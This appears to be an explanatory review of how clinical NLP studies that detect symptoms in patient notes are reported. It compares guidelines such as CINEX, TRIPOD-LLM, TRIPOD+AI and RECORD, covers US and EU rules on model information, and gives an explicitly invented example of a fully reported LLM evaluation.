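The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified products. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes predictive decision support have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", a set often called a model card. These attributes cover much of what papers leave out. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists intended and out-of-scope uses and descriptions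 of the training and test data, among others. Nonalgorithmic also lists validation, performance and plans for monitoring.

On October 26, 2026, ONC finalized the HTI-5 rule, which removes these requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer face certification audits of how they manage risks and monitor changes in performance. The rule, published on October 28 as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days later. Nonalgorithmic gives the effective date as December 28, so the old requirements still apply in early December.

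ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. It is probably right about clinicians. But most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. This objection seems strong, because those staff make almost every decision described above. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's device review. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

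In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or monitoring patients. The EU's AI Act adds "high-risk" duties when an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Those duties include telling users the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a political agreement in May 2026 kept medical devices under these rules. But the same agreement postponed the duties for AI in products from August 2026 to August 2, 2028, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, which expected formal adoption in July. On that timetable, hospitals will have to rely on the existing device rules until August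 2028.

Whether these rules cover a symptom detector depends on who supplies it, how it works and what it is for.

| Use | US model-card rule, until December 28, 2026 | EU device rules | EU high-risk AI duties, once they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers count symptoms in a dataset | No | Generally no | Generally no |
| A hospital runs published code to find patients for follow-up | No | Possibly, with special conditions for in-house devices | Possibly |
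| A record supplier's trained model or LLM flags patients for clinicians | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the device needs outside assessment |
| A record supplier's hand-written rules flag patients for clinicians | Not as predictive decision support | Usually | Probably not |

The US rule covers trained models and LLMs because it defines predictive tools as those that derive relationships from training data, and it counts classification as an output. But Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the duty applies only to tools supplied as part of certified software. A hospital that downloads a detector from a research paper gets no model card under this rule, before or after the repeal, and the paper may be its only source of information about the detector.

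### Wouldn't the hospital have to test it anyway?

A hospital should test a symptom detector locally even if the paper describing it is complete. Performance often changes at a new site, and a clinic can't learn from a paper how common breathlessness is in its own notes. One could argue that the omissions therefore matter little, but the need for local testing isn't enough to show that.

A paper that reports these details reduces the number of notes a hospital must label to test the detector, and makes the result easier to understand. With a reported recall of 0.90, the hospital can plan to label 6,950 notes instead of 19,250. With the annotation guideline, its labellers can apply the same definition of breathlessness as the original team. If recall then comes out at 0.70, the hospital can compare its results with the published ones for each type of note, and run any published test examples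 to check that it installed the software correctly. Without these details, it would know that the detector had failed but have little to help it find out why.

Good reporting can also let a hospital reject a detector without testing it. For example, a clinic for older adults can quickly rule out a detector if the paper states that it was trained only on children's notes, or that its recall for breathlessness was 0.60.

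## Which reporting standards apply, and what does each require?

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a paper must state. It covers only the write-up, so a badly designed study can meet every item if the researchers describe it honestly. The EQUATOR Network, an international initiative to improve reporting in health research, lists guidelines for many types of study. Until August 2026, researchers who extract symptoms from clinical notes had no consensus guideline for their kind of work and had to adapt others.

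### Why the general guidelines fit poorly

If researchers ran the invented breathlessness detector on a year of notes and then tested whether breathless patients stay longer in hospital, the obvious guideline would be RECORD, which covers observational studies of routinely collected data such as health records and insurance claims. *The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement* (Benchimol, Smeeth and colleagues, 2015) added 13 items to STROBE, an older checklist for observational studies in general, and researchers use the two together.

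RECORD suits most of this study. The researchers would have to report how many patients remained at each stage, the patients' demographic and clinical characteristics, and the precision of their main estimates, for example as 95% confidence intervals. They would also have to list every code or algorithm they used to define breathlessness. Benchimol and colleagues say researchers should publish such lists even if they consider them their intellectual property, unless law or contract protects the list. If the researchers can publish a list only on their own website, it should stay there for at least ten years.

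These items work best for diagnosis codes. A team can publish its list of codes or its dictionary of symptom terms, but a trained classifier has no such list. An LLM's answers depend on the model version, the prompt and the settings, which RECORD's checklist does not mention. RECORD also requires validation results only for algorithms that select the study's patients (item 6.2). If the detector instead supplies the outcome, item 7.1 requires authors to report the algorithm but not its recall, although the accompanying explanation encourages them to describe any validation.

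RECORD also has no item on who labelled the medical records or by what rules. Benchimol and colleagues name medical records as one of the most common reference standards for checking codes, but for a symptom detector the record is also the input, so readers need these labelling details.

The other main candidate is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) explain in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that most such models estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now or will have some outcome later. Shao and colleagues' dementia models fit this description. A symptom detector instead finds what a clinician wrote about symptoms, and researchers then use the result as a variable elsewhere, quite possibly in a prediction model.

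TRIPOD+AI does not cover annotation in any detail, probably because the outcome in a typical prediction study, such as death or readmission, is already in the record and needs no annotation guideline. Some of it is still useful for symptom studies. Its glossary defines evaluation data as having no participants in common with the training data, which would rule out the leakage described earlier. It also avoids the word "validation", which some researchers use for tuning a model and others for testing it.

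The general guidelines included some items that did not apply to NLP researchers' work, while other items they needed were missing or unclear. Kersloot and colleagues suspected that this was why NLP researchers seldom used them.

### Attempts to fill the gap

Wang, Patterson and colleagues (2019), in *Transparent Reporting on Research Using Unstructured Electronic Health Record Data*, pointed out that existing guidance treated free text and structured fields alike. For studies that compare the benefits and harms of treatments, they recommended what to report about the steps that turn text into a variable. Their intended readers include the regulators and insurers who rely on such studies.

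This is needed because detection errors can bias a comparison of treatments. Suppose a study compares breathlessness in patients on two drugs, and the detector misses more cases among patients on one drug because a different clinic treats them. That drug would look safer than it is. But Wang, Patterson and colleagues meant their recommendations to supplement other guidance, and the recommendations are more useful to a team that studies treatments than to one that builds a detector.

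Kersloot and colleagues wrote for the builders. Their sixteen recommendations from 2020 fall into five groups:

- **Systems (three).** Describe how the system works and how it differs from any existing version, publish the source code, and name the version of each ontology.
- **Data (three).** Publish the data or find another way to give access, describe where the reference standard came from, and describe and cite any external dataset.
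- **Evaluation (three).** Report precision, recall and F-score, with a reason for each choice of measure. Analyse the errors. If the system does not produce probabilities, decide before the test what result will count as good.
- **Presentation (two).** Put the results in a table, preferably with a confusion matrix, and give the numbers behind any figure.
- **Generalisability (five).** Compare the system with others on the same data and test the difference for significance, describe the setting, test on external data before claiming that the system generalises, discuss possible bias, and state the population, type of text and language for which it is suitable.

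Several of the sixteen recommendations concern how to do a study rather than how to report it. For example, a team without a second dataset cannot test on one, though it can drop the claim to generalise. The recommendation to define a good result in advance is valuable, and neither of the newer checklists described below includes it. Surprisingly, none of the sixteen covers the number of labellers, the annotation guideline or inter-annotator agreement, although 40 of the 77 studies in the review used manual annotations as their reference standard.

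*Recommended practices and ethical considerations for natural language processing-assisted observational research* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a scoping review of observational studies that used NLP to obtain some of their data. According to a summary by the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), the reviewers found that some papers put details of the NLP in the main text, some in an appendix and some only in a cited reference. Readers can easily miss details scattered in this way. The amount of detail also varied, and researchers were inconsistent about citing the studies that had measured how well their software worked.

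In *Towards a Reporting Guideline for Studies on Information Extraction from Clinical Texts* (2024), Reichenpfader and Denecke proposed a list of 28 things that a paper should report. They developed it from a form they had designed to record the details of each study in their recent review of 34 studies of information extraction from radiology reports. They checked that the list included all 15 of Davidson and colleagues' criteria, but no expert panel had reviewed it.

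### CINEX

That list became the starting point for the Clinical Information Extraction Reporting Guideline (CINEX), which appeared online on August 8, 2026. *The consensus-based CINEX guideline for reporting clinical information extraction studies* (Reichenpfader, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) is designed for any method, including hand-written rules, trained classifiers and LLMs. It covers the main ways to set up the task, including labelling whole notes and marking individual mentions, but excludes summarisation.

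The developers refined the list with a Delphi survey, in which experts rate each item separately, see the group's ratings and comments, and then rate again. An item passed if its mean score was at least 8 out of 10, with a standard deviation of no more than 2, for both relevance and "maturity". The panel rejected an item only if its mean score was 3 or less. These thresholds match those in the team's protocol, *Improving the Reporting Quality of Studies on Information Extraction From Clinical Texts* (Reichenpfader, Müller and Denecke, 2025).

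| Stage | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | | 28 items |
| Survey round 1 | 20 (19 valid responses) | 2 items added, 23 revised |
| Survey round 2 | 15 | 21 items accepted |
| Survey round 3 | 12 | 7 more accepted |
| Online meeting, October 2025 | 12 | Hardware details accepted; anatomical region merged into another item |

The final checklist has 29 items. The panel rejected none of the draft's topics, which could mean that the draft was good or that the panel and the draft's authors thought alike. Nine of the 20 experts worked in Switzerland, where the project is based, and the organisers recruited partly through their own contacts. Some of the paper's authors also voted. Reichenpfader and colleagues acknowledge all this, and add that a list derived from radiology papers may neglect the problems of other specialties.

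| Domain | Items | What the paper must report |
|---|---|---|
| Information model | 1–5 | A definition and example of each type of information; any clinical or data model; links to standard vocabularies; the handling of negation, uncertainty, timing and symptoms of other people, such as relatives |
| Architecture | 6–10 | The task; the system, with software versions; text cleaning; training settings or exact prompts, and how the team chose them; hardware |
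| Data | 11–19 | How the team selected the notes, with counts at each step; the split into training and test sets; origin, type, dates, specialty and language of the notes; the population and the share of positive cases; ethical approval |
| Annotation | 20–24 | The method of labelling; the labellers' number, background and training; the annotation guideline; the tools; agreement and how the team settled disagreements |
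| Outcome | 25–29 | Performance for each type of information and overall; statistical validation; external validation; availability of data and code |

If an item does not apply, the authors have to say why. For the breathlessness detector, they could probably write that they used no clinical information model (item 2) because they were looking for a single symptom.

Three items are especially useful for symptom studies. Under item 5, a team would have to explain how it handles negated and past symptoms, such as "denies breathlessness" and "breathless two years ago". Item 16 requires the share of positive cases in the source, the sample and each split. A team that raised the share of breathless patients from 2% in the source to 30% in the sample would have to report both figures, and a hospital could then work out what precision to expect. Item 25 requires a confusion matrix for classification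 tasks, an error analysis, the formula for each measure and the method of averaging.

The checklist's most important gap concerns patients. Items 11 and 12 require the number of documents, sentences, words or tokens, but no item requires the number of patients. Item 16 covers the population that the data might represent but doesn't mention age, sex or ethnicity, even though reviewers have complained about missing demographics since at least 2019.

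The final checklist also omits confidence intervals, which Reichenpfader and Denecke included in their 2024 draft. Item 26 covers only "any statistical validation procedures applied", so a team that calculated no intervals could meet this item by stating that it applied no such procedures. The draft also called for authors to make annotation guidelines available, but item 22 of the final checklist only requires them to describe the guideline and state whether it is public.

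Reichenpfader and colleagues compared their 29 CINEX items with four other guidelines. They judged that TRIPOD-LLM, described below, fully covers 15 of the items, partly covers nine and omits five, while TRIPOD+AI fully covers 11, partly covers six and omits 12. None of the four guidelines covers the handling of negation and timing, which is a strong argument for a separate checklist. However, because the comparison was based on CINEX's own items, it can't show what CINEX lacks. It also did not include RECORD.

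When CINEX was published, nobody had yet applied it to a set of published papers, so it isn't clear how consistently two readers would score the same paper. Its developers found some items hard to word concisely, particularly the one on performance, and advise authors to use the checklist with the longer explanatory document. They plan to update the checklist every three years, or sooner if methods change a lot.

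### TRIPOD-LLM and REFINE

TRIPOD-LLM extends TRIPOD+AI to studies of LLMs in health care, including those that do not involve prediction. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study. Whether the rest apply depends on the study's design and the LLM's task, and a website generates the list of applicable items once researchers select both.

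A study that labels whole notes as breathless or not comes under "classification", and one that marks individual mentions comes under "text processing". The items that matter most for symptom extraction are these:

- **Data (5a–5e).** The sources and make-up of the text, the dates of the oldest and newest items, the cleaning, and the handling of missing and imbalanced data.
- **Model and settings (6a, 6c).** The model's name, version and last training date, and the details of how it generated text, such as the temperature and random seed.
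- **Annotation (8a–8c).** The annotation guideline with examples, the number and background of the labellers, the share of the data that more than one person labelled, and their agreement.
- **Prompting (9a, 9b).** How the team designed and selected the prompts, and which data it used to do so.
- **Data and code (14e, 14f).** Whether and how others can obtain them.
- **Participants (16a–16d).** The flow of patients or documents through the study, their main characteristics, and the number of participants and outcomes in each analysis.

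Items 16a to 16d, which cover participants, apply to only two of the four research designs, "LLM evaluation" and "LLM evaluation in healthcare settings". The other two are developing a new model, which includes substantially fine-tuning an existing one, and working on methods such as better prompting. A team that fine-tunes a model to find breathlessness and selects only the development design therefore gets a checklist with no items on participants.

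Gallifant and colleagues note that a study can have more than one design and should then report the items for each. Most teams that build a detector also test it, so they arguably should select evaluation as well. But the guideline defines evaluation as testing an existing LLM, so a team could reasonably conclude that testing its own new model does not count. The team would still have to describe its text under item 5 but could leave out patient details.

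The items on results are also weak for symptom extraction. Item 17 requires papers to report performance on "pre-specified metrics" and refers to item 7a, which applies to tasks such as summarising, translating and giving long answers to questions, but not to classification or text processing. Item 7c requires evaluation studies to define their metrics but doesn't specify any, so a paper could report F1 alone and comply.

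TRIPOD-LLM does not require confidence intervals either. The nearest item, 19b, requires authors to discuss the study's limitations and their effect on "statistical uncertainty". A sentence in the discussion about the small test set would satisfy this item.

Some of this may be due to haste, since Gallifant and colleagues used an accelerated process to keep up with LLM research. They invited 56 people to rate the draft items, 26 responded, and the consensus meeting began the day before the survey closed. They planned to review the checklist every three months, so the current version on the website may differ from the published one, and authors should use the current one.

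*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, published online in February 2026, is broader still. An international group developed it with a modified Delphi survey. It covers foundation models, which are large models that users can adapt to many tasks, whether they work with text, images, structured data or a combination. TRIPOD-LLM and CINEX are a closer fit for studies that use only clinical notes, while REFINE makes more sense for a system that processes a patient's notes and chest X-ray together.

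### Which item covers which omission

The table below matches the omissions from earlier sections with the wording of the three checklists. "Partly" means an item covers the general subject, but authors could comply without giving the omitted detail.

| Omission | CINEX | TRIPOD-LLM | RECORD with STROBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | **Gap** | 16a, 16d (evaluation designs only) | STROBE 13a, RECORD 13.1 |
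| Age, sex and ethnicity | Partly: 16 | Partly: 16b (evaluation designs only) | STROBE 14a |
| Number and type of notes | 11, 12, 14 | 5a, 5b; also 16a for evaluation designs | Partly: STROBE 8 |
| Over-sampling and original prevalence | 11, 16 | Partly: 5e, 16a | Partly: RECORD 13.1 |
| Handling of negation and timing | 5 | **Gap** | Partly: RECORD 7.1 |
| Recall and precision | 25 | Partly: 7c, 17 | Partly: RECORD 6.2, if the detector selects the patients |
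| The four counts | 25, for classification | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Confidence intervals | **Gap** | **Gap** | STROBE 16a, for the study's main estimates |
| Annotation guideline | Partly: 22 (description, and whether it is public) | 8a | **Gap** |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 24 | 8b | **Gap** |
| Code | 29 | 14f | RECORD 22.1 |
| Exact prompt | 9 | Partly: 6c, 9a, 9b | Partly: RECORD 7.1 |
| Model version and settings | Partly: 7 | 6a, 6c | **Gap** |

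No single checklist covers everything. STROBE is strong on patients and statistical precision because epidemiologists wrote it for studies of people. CINEX is strong on text and labels, and its weaknesses are nearly the opposite of STROBE's. TRIPOD-LLM is the best of the three on model settings, and for evaluation designs it also requires the date a team ran a closed model (item 7c). It does not clearly require the verbatim prompt, since a general account of how the team designed the prompt would meet most of the wording.

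The row on code looks better than it should, because a paper can meet the CINEX and TRIPOD-LLM items by stating that its code is not available. The same is true of data. Such a statement tells readers that the code or data is unavailable, but they still can't rerun the study.

STROBE's item on confidence intervals covers the main estimates of an observational study, such as the difference in length of stay between patients with and without breathlessness. In a paper evaluating a symptom detector, the main estimates are recall, specificity and precision, so it seems natural to apply the item to them.

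### A thin paragraph, rewritten

Suppose the breathlessness detector is an LLM with a written prompt, and the paper gives its results like this:

> We tested an LLM on 1,000 notes from our hospital. It detected breathlessness with an F1 of 0.893, which shows that LLMs can extract symptoms accurately.

Here is a version that meets most of the items above. All the details are invented, and some would normally go in the methods section.

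> We took a random sample of 1,000 adults from the 8,412 who came to our emergency department with a cough, fever or chest complaint in 2025. We used one English-language physician's note per patient and did not over-sample likely cases. The patients' median age was 63, and 540 were women. Hospital records listed 640 as White, 150 as Black and 90 as Asian, and gave another ethnicity or none for 120. We developed the prompt on notes from 100 other patients. A physician trained two emergency nurses in two practice rounds, each on 25 notes from other patients. The nurses then independently labelled every study note. They counted breathlessness only if the note recorded it as present at this visit. They agreed on 950 notes (Cohen's kappa 0.88), and the physician settled the other 50. The final labels recorded breathlessness in 300 notes (30%). Supplement 1 contains the annotation guideline, which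 the three revised after each practice round. We ran Model X, version 2.1, on our own computers in March 2026 with the temperature set to 0. We instructed the model to answer "yes" or "no" and to ignore denied symptoms, past symptoms and family history; Supplement 2 contains the exact prompt. We counted unreadable replies as "no". There were four, all for notes without breathlessness. The model found 270 of the 300 notes with breathlessness and missed 30. It wrongly flagged 35 of the other 700 and correctly left 665 unflagged. Recall was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.93), specificity 0.95 (0.93 to 0.96), precision 0.885 (0.84 to 0.92) and F1 0.893. Recall was 0.92 in patients under 65 (110 of 120) and 0.89 in older patients (160 of 180). It was 0.91 in White patients (182 of 200), 0.89 in Black patients (40 of 45) and 0.84 in Asian patients (21 of 25), but the last figure is very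 uncertain (0.65 to 0.94). A keyword search with a negation rule had a recall of 0.80 (240 of 300) and a specificity of 0.90 (630 of 700) on the same notes. Of the 35 false alarms, 21 came from past episodes. Of the 30 missed cases, 18 had indirect wording such as "can't finish a sentence". We have not tested the system at another hospital. The code is public. The notes are confidential, but Supplement 3 lists the final label and the model's answer for each one.

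The new version is much longer but would still fit on about a page, and the team would have had most of the extra facts anyway. A hospital could use it to calculate the precision to expect in its own clinic, and would know to check past episodes first. It could also see that the sample contains no children and only patients with certain complaints.

The opening paragraph meets STROBE's items on participants and most of CINEX's items on data. The labelling details meet CINEX items 21, 22 and 24, and TRIPOD-LLM's stricter item on the annotation guideline. Including the prompt meets CINEX item 9, and the requirement to report the temperature comes from TRIPOD-LLM. The four counts, the keyword search and the error analysis cover most of CINEX item 25.

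The rule for unreadable replies fits loosely under TRIPOD-LLM item 6d, which covers a model's original and processed output. None of the three checklists specifically requires recall for each ethnic group, though STROBE requires authors to describe any subgroup analyses they do. The team could still have met the wording of CINEX if it had described the population only in general terms and left out the patients' ages and every confidence interval.

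### Which guideline for which study

The choice of checklist depends mainly on the paper's purpose. If the paper presents or tests a detector, CINEX should be the main checklist. If it uses a detector to study patients, RECORD should be the main checklist, and an appendix or earlier paper should describe the detector in enough detail.

A few other guidelines apply once a system is tested with patients. Collins and colleagues list DECIDE-AI for the early clinical evaluation of decision-support systems, CONSORT-AI for reports of clinical trials and SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols. These matter less at present because so few symptom detectors reach this stage.

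| Study | Example | Main guideline | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds or tests a detector that uses rules or a trained classifier | Divita and colleagues | CINEX | STROBE's items on patients; confidence intervals |
| Builds or tests a detector that uses an LLM | McMurry and colleagues (2025) | CINEX | The same, plus TRIPOD-LLM's items on settings and date |
| Uses a detector to study patients | Scharp and colleagues | RECORD with STROBE | The 2019 recommendations on unstructured records; CINEX for the detector |
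| Predicts a diagnosis or later outcome, partly from notes | Shao and colleagues | TRIPOD+AI, or TRIPOD-LLM if an LLM makes the prediction | CINEX for variables taken from text |
| Reads notes and images with one model | | REFINE | CINEX for the text |
| Tests a detector in live care | | DECIDE-AI, or CONSORT-AI for a trial | CINEX, unless an earlier paper covers the detector |

Some studies don't clearly fit one row of the table. BERT-style classifiers are language models, but they don't generate text one word after another, which is how Gallifant and colleagues describe LLMs. CINEX is the safer choice for studies that use them because its items apply to any method.

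Authors can complete one checklist and add the items it lacks, because the checklists overlap heavily. A team with an LLM-based detector could complete CINEX and then add the number of patients, their age, sex and ethnicity, the confidence intervals, the model's temperature setting and the date of the run. If the journal requires TRIPOD-LLM instead, the team should select an evaluation design as well as any other design that applies, so that the items on participants appear, and then add the four counts, the exact prompt and the rules for negation.

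## Why are these details left out, and do reporting guidelines change that?

No one seems to have surveyed clinical NLP researchers about why their papers leave out details. The usual explanations come from reviewers and other researchers, who inferred them from published papers or drew on their own experience. Some of these explanations fit the pattern of omissions much better than others.

### No standard, or different audiences?

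Until CINEX appeared in August 2026, there was no consensus guideline for reporting studies that extract information from clinical notes. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers use NLP in so many kinds of study. The lack of a guideline plausibly explains some of the missing details. For example, a team that has never seen a checklist item on negation may not think to describe how its system handles "denies chest pain".

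A lack of reporting standards does not explain missing ages and patient numbers, because the STROBE guideline has called for both since 2007. Researchers also don't always follow the standards that exist. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) assessed 53 papers with models that predict how COVID-19 patients will fare. They checked the studies that used ordinary regression against the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, and these studies met an average of only 38.1% of the applicable items.

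Another explanation is that clinical and computing journals expect papers to report different things. Spasic and Nenadic (2020), in *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, found 149 papers that fitted their topic but dropped 39 (26%) for not adequately describing the data, the task, the method or the evaluation. They observed that some papers concentrated on the clinical side and neglected the computing. Different expectations are probably part of the reason, but they did not compare the two kinds of journal. They also searched only MEDLINE, which mainly covers biomedical journals, so they would have missed many computing papers that give few details about patients.

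Denaxas, Direk and colleagues (2017) put more weight on training in *Methods for enhancing the reproducibility of biomedical research findings*. Many people who analyse health records have never learned software development, and some don't think of their analysis scripts as software that they should test and document. This is a plausible reason why researchers don't share code, but Denaxas and colleagues were arguing for better tools and did not survey researchers.

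### Space, software and rewards

Space limits are a weak excuse for most omissions, since journals commonly accept online supplements, which can hold even a long annotation guideline.

Using commercial software is a better reason for withholding code than for not naming the program. The results table of the 2019 symptom review lists at least part of the text-processing software as "unspecified" for six of the 27 papers. One of these is the heart failure study by Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, which very probably used the same program as Byrd and colleagues, whose entry names both the program and the IBM toolkit behind it. Hosted LLMs are a more serious obstacle to reporting because researchers sometimes can't find out which version they used, as Chen, Maddali and colleagues discovered at their own hospital.

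Researchers also get little in return for making their work reusable. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers may not have time to help other people run their systems. Spasic and Nenadic note that labels are specific to a task, so labelled notes rarely get a second use. They can be reused when many teams work on the same problem. For example, a 2010 competition released 871 labelled documents from three US health care organisations, and six of the 110 studies in Spasic and Nenadic's final sample used them.

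Denaxas and colleagues recommend giving code and algorithms their own permanent identifiers so that others can cite them. Citations would give the developers some academic credit, but they do not fund user support, such as help with installation errors.

### Details that nobody recorded

Some details are missing because the researchers never worked them out. None of the 53 COVID-19 papers fully reported a sample size calculation, and many of the teams probably never did one. Some teams that left out inter-annotator agreement probably never calculated it either, which isn't possible if only one person labelled each note.

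Denaxas and colleagues write that researchers often turn to reporting guidelines only just before publication. By then it may be too late to find out how many notes they excluded at each step, or which version of a hosted model they used.

Other details are hard to put into words. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, spent eight months with seven cancer research teams that used an LLM to extract facts from patient notes. The clinicians knew where to look in a record and which notes to trust, but they had trouble getting the LLM to do the same in 12 of 14 tasks. The instructions for the other two needed little revision.

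The tasks concerned cancer rather than symptoms, and writing instructions for an LLM is not the same as writing a methods section, but the difficulty is probably similar. A nurse who labels notes for breathlessness may distrust a sentence that looks copied from last month's note without ever stating this as a rule. If the annotation guideline doesn't mention it, publishing the guideline won't help a second team reproduce that judgement.

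### How much does privacy explain?

Privacy is a good reason to withhold clinical notes, but a much weaker reason to withhold most of the other things that papers omit.

| Material | Does patient privacy prevent publication? |
|---|---|
| Original notes | Usually |
| De-identified notes | Often, because unusual details can still identify someone |
| A model trained on the notes | Sometimes, because it may have memorised parts of them |
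| Each note's label and the system's answer, under a random number | Rarely, except for very rare symptoms |
| Totals by age, sex and ethnicity | Rarely, except in very small samples |
| Confusion matrix | Rarely |
| Annotation guideline and prompt | No, if the examples are invented |
| Rules, dictionary and code | No, if the team removes names and quotations from notes |

Privacy doesn't seem to be the main cause. If it were, papers would generally leave out the items at the top of the table and include those at the bottom, such as annotation guidelines and confusion matrices. Rahman's and Kersloot's teams found that few papers include either.

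Studies with little or no private text to protect omit similar details. Denaxas and colleagues cite a review of research with structured UK health records, in which only 5.1% of studies published all the clinical codes they had used to define diseases and other variables, even though a list of codes contains no information about any patient.

*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (Unger, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 studies of LLMs in kidney medicine. Thirteen were about patient education, and many of these gave the models common questions from websites or search engines. The reviewers still found that papers often left out details of the prompts and seldom shared code. One paper tested ChatGPT without stating the version.

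Other institutional barriers are harder to dismiss. Davidson and colleagues list inconsistent decisions by regulators, worries about legal liability because the software resembles a medical device, and fears about cybersecurity. For these reasons, a cautious hospital might refuse to release a dictionary of symptom terms, even though it contains no patient data. An outsider could not tell whether the hospital had refused or the researchers had not bothered to share it.

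### Checking a study without publishing its notes

There are several ways to let outsiders check results while protecting patients, but none of them works for every study.

Researchers can use a credentialed dataset such as MIMIC after they complete training and sign an agreement. Spasic and Nenadic value it because different teams can test their systems on the same notes, which is rare in clinical NLP. However, MIMIC comes from a single hospital, and its notes are mainly about patients in intensive care. Many of these patients are sedated or on ventilators and can't describe their symptoms, so a detector that works well on their notes may do badly in a general clinic. A team that develops a system on private notes could also test it on MIMIC to give outsiders at least one result to check, but it would usually have to label the MIMIC notes itself.

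De-identification can also remove information that a study needs. Sivaraman and colleagues preferred their hospital's original records because the automatic redaction often removed important dates and other useful details. A missing date could make it impossible to tell whether a patient was breathless this week or two years ago. The panel that developed CINEX discussed a separate item on de-identification but did not keep it. Reichenpfader and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the guideline less specific for studies of sensitive text.

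Secure research environments let approved people analyse records without taking copies away. The US Veterans Health Administration gives its researchers central access to records from many sites, and nine of the 110 studies in Spasic and Nenadic's review used its data. Such an environment would suit reproduction well because a second team could use exactly the same notes. The main limit is that access is restricted, as it is for the veterans' notes that Forbush and colleagues labelled. A closed environment may also block connections to hosted LLMs or lack the hardware to run a large model locally.

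Synthetic notes avoid most of the privacy problem, but whoever writes them decides how patients and clinicians express themselves. In one of the kidney studies in Unger's review, Microsoft's Copilot had a median score of five out of five on ten simulated sets of laboratory results. Anyone could repeat that test, but a good score on synthetic records is weak evidence of performance on real ones. If an LLM writes synthetic notes from real ones, the hospital also needs to check that the LLM has not copied parts of the originals.

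The other option is to send the code to the data. Denaxas and colleagues suggest packaging an analysis as a virtual machine that includes the operating system and all the software. This would avoid problems like the Java mismatch that Névéol and colleagues' analysts ran into. But a virtual machine can't contain a hosted LLM, and the hospital has to trust outside code enough to run it. The outside team also can't read the notes to see why its system failed, so it depends on local staff to describe the errors.

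### Has reporting improved over time?

The 2019 symptom review found no trend in its eight quality indicators. According to its table, the nine papers published up to 2009 met an average of 5.8 indicators, the ten from 2012 to 2016 met 6.5, and the eight from 2017 met 5.6. The review could have missed a modest change in either direction, because it covered so few papers and most of the indicators were easy to meet.

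Davidson and colleagues' figures show that radiology papers improved on one subject between 2015 and 2019. Their conclusion that there was no clear overall improvement is a little too pessimistic, partly because they judged the trend by eye.

| Papers that gave the size of the… | 2015 (22 papers) | 2019 (55 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 45.5% | 74.5% |
| Test set | 40.9% | 78.2% |
| Validation set | 31.8% | 56.4% |

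The rise for test sets is probably too large to be due to chance. It may partly reflect a change in methods, since no paper in 2015 relied on deep learning alone and 14 did in 2019. Researchers normally have to divide their data to train such models, but not always to write rules by hand, so reporting could have improved even if researchers became no more careful.

### What happened after TRIPOD+AI?

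In the most direct test of a recent guideline, *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compared orthopaedic abstracts about AI prediction models from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI appeared in April 2024 with those from the 18 months after.

| The abstract gave… | Before (214 abstracts) | After (308 abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one performance measure | 96.7% | 98.4% |
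| Number of participants | 82.2% | 75.0% |
| Number of outcome events | 36.0% | 44.5% |
| Both of these numbers | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Results with confidence intervals or similar | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about nine percentage points in the reporting of confidence intervals to a rise of about five, so a large improvement is unlikely. Reporting of outcome events may really have risen. Because abstracts have strict word limits, some authors may have replaced the number of participants with the number of events, but both changes could also be due to chance.

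No abstract in either period met all four of Singh's criteria, which were a performance measure, both numbers, confidence intervals and registration. This result makes the reporting look worse than it was, because the registration criterion alone ruled out all but four of the 522 abstracts.

Singh scored the abstracts alone and did not check the full papers, which may contain the missing details. The second period began as soon as the guideline was published, so it includes many papers that were already written. The before-and-after comparison also has no control group. If newcomers with little training entered the field in 2024, reporting might have become worse without TRIPOD+AI, and the comparison would not show the guideline's effect.

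The COVID-19 comparison is not a second test, because the machine-learning studies were scored against a checklist that didn't exist when they were published. Partheniadis and colleagues found that these studies met 28.4% of TRIPOD+AI items on average, about ten percentage points below the regression studies' score on the older TRIPOD. All 53 papers came out between 2020 and 2023, and TRIPOD+AI came out in 2024. TRIPOD+AI also requires more than TRIPOD, and a paper got credit for an item only if it met every part that applied. The gap therefore doesn't show that machine-learning researchers report less.

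The low scores on both checklists are more informative. For example, these papers did not report sensitivity in external validation for 39 of their 71 models. A hospital would have trouble using such a model for the reasons given earlier, whichever checklist the paper should have followed.

Unger and colleagues' kidney review also can't show whether a guideline works, because it used TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, to assess papers found in July 2024. Most of the papers described their background and aims well but were incomplete on data, prompts, code and fairness. These results provide a baseline for a later comparison, although studies of chatbots that answer patients' questions are quite different from studies of symptom extraction.

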